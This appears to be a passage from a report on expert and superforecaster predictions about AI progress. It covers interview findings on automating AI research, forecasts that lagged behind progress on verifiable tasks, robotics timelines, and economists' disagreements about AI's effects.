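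Interviews help to explain the spread. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about whether there would be enough computing power. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies. Company researchers had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, while academics noted that companies have investors to impress. Both groups have a point, but the sample is small, and most of the 182 people invited did not take part.

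How far should anyone trust these experts? On tasks with answers that a computer can check, they have been much too slow. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. It took three. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave only a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. In late 2025 the same panel predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030, and a model reached it almost at once, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. (That score meant solving five problems out of 15, so it was a smaller leap than it sounds.)

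Their forecasts for physical work may be more accurate. In 2023 the researchers predicted that it would take 17 years before AI could wire a new house, and no advance in robotics as of 2026 suggests that this estimate is far too long.

Success in forecasting benchmarks is also weak evidence of who is right on the larger question. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at forecasting AI progress in 2025. Many of them agreed about the next year's scores but disagreed about what the scores would mean. Economists are similarly divided. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will come.
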